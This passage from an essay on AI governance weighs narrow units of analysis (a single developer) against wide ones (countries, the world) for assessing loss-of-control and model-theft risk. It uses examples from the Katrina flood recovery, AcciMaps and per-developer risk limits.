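A narrow unit makes it clear who has to do what. A regulator can require Company A to cut off an intruder within ten minutes. The regulator can then hire people to break in, time the response and fine the company if it is too slow. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* keeps its boundary at the developer for a similar reason. It acknowledges that this seems to understate the stakes, since a theft from one company could mean the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous model through society. But it argues that merging the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

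The case for combining several levels is that people can meet every narrow requirement and still fail to prevent the harm. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares AI governance to the recovery from Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. The authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends starting from the harm, mapping the people and systems that produce it, and then deciding where to intervene. New Orleans would still need flood defences even if it repaired everything else, because it lies below sea level.

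The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The same essay recommends that organisations assess their own uses of AI and leave systemic risks to others. It therefore supports using a wide unit to decide who should act and a narrower one to set the duties that follow. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust the wide analysis, because widening the unit has drawbacks.

One drawback is weaker data. Company A can time its own managers, but it has to guess at Company B's security and knows even less about a foreign intelligence agency. Each guess adds an assumption that the analyst is free to choose. If an estimate multiplies two numbers, each of which could be half or double its stated value, the highest possible result is 16 times the lowest. With five such numbers, it is 1,024 times the lowest. Errors in opposite directions will partly cancel out, unless the analyst chooses the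 numbers to favor a particular answer. A company that didn't want to pay for security could assume that every thief would switch to its rival and conclude that security was useless.

Widening the unit can also blur responsibility. If an AcciMap of a theft included twenty decision-makers, each could blame the other nineteen. But a narrow unit can put the blame in the wrong place. Rasmussen observes that workers routinely depart from written rules to get their jobs done, so after almost any accident investigators can find somebody who broke one. The investigators of the Uber crash avoided both problems by naming the operator's failure as the probable cause and also setting out what the company had done wrong.

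The best starting point depends on the decision:

| Decision | Unit to start from | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a slow response to intruders | One developer | Widen if nearly all the thieves would switch to another developer |
| Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weaker | Every developer an attacker could choose | Widen to states if governments could make the rival improve |
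| Setting a national security standard | All developers in the country | Narrow to each developer to assign duties, and widen if thieves can get a similar model abroad |
| Restricting chip exports | The competing states | Narrow to chipmakers if the result depends on how fast they expand |
| Judging whether the total risk is acceptable | The world | Narrow to states and companies to find somebody who can act |

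A single narrow unit is enough when one actor controls the cause and others would not react much, as with most repairs inside a company. It is also right in an emergency, because the engineer on duty shouldn't delay cutting off an intruder to model international politics. Analyzing several levels is worth the extra work when the decision depends on what others will do, or when many small risks add up to one that the public has to bear.

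A regulator can use both the country and the developer as units. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model their own risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Suppose a country accepts a 4 per cent chance a year that thieves copy at least one of its dangerous AI models. If two developers have such models and their risks are independent, each can have a limit of about 2 per cent. If a third developer builds one, the limit has to fall to about 1.35 per cent each. Each developer can test whether it meets the limit, but can't work out what the limit should be from its own records alone.
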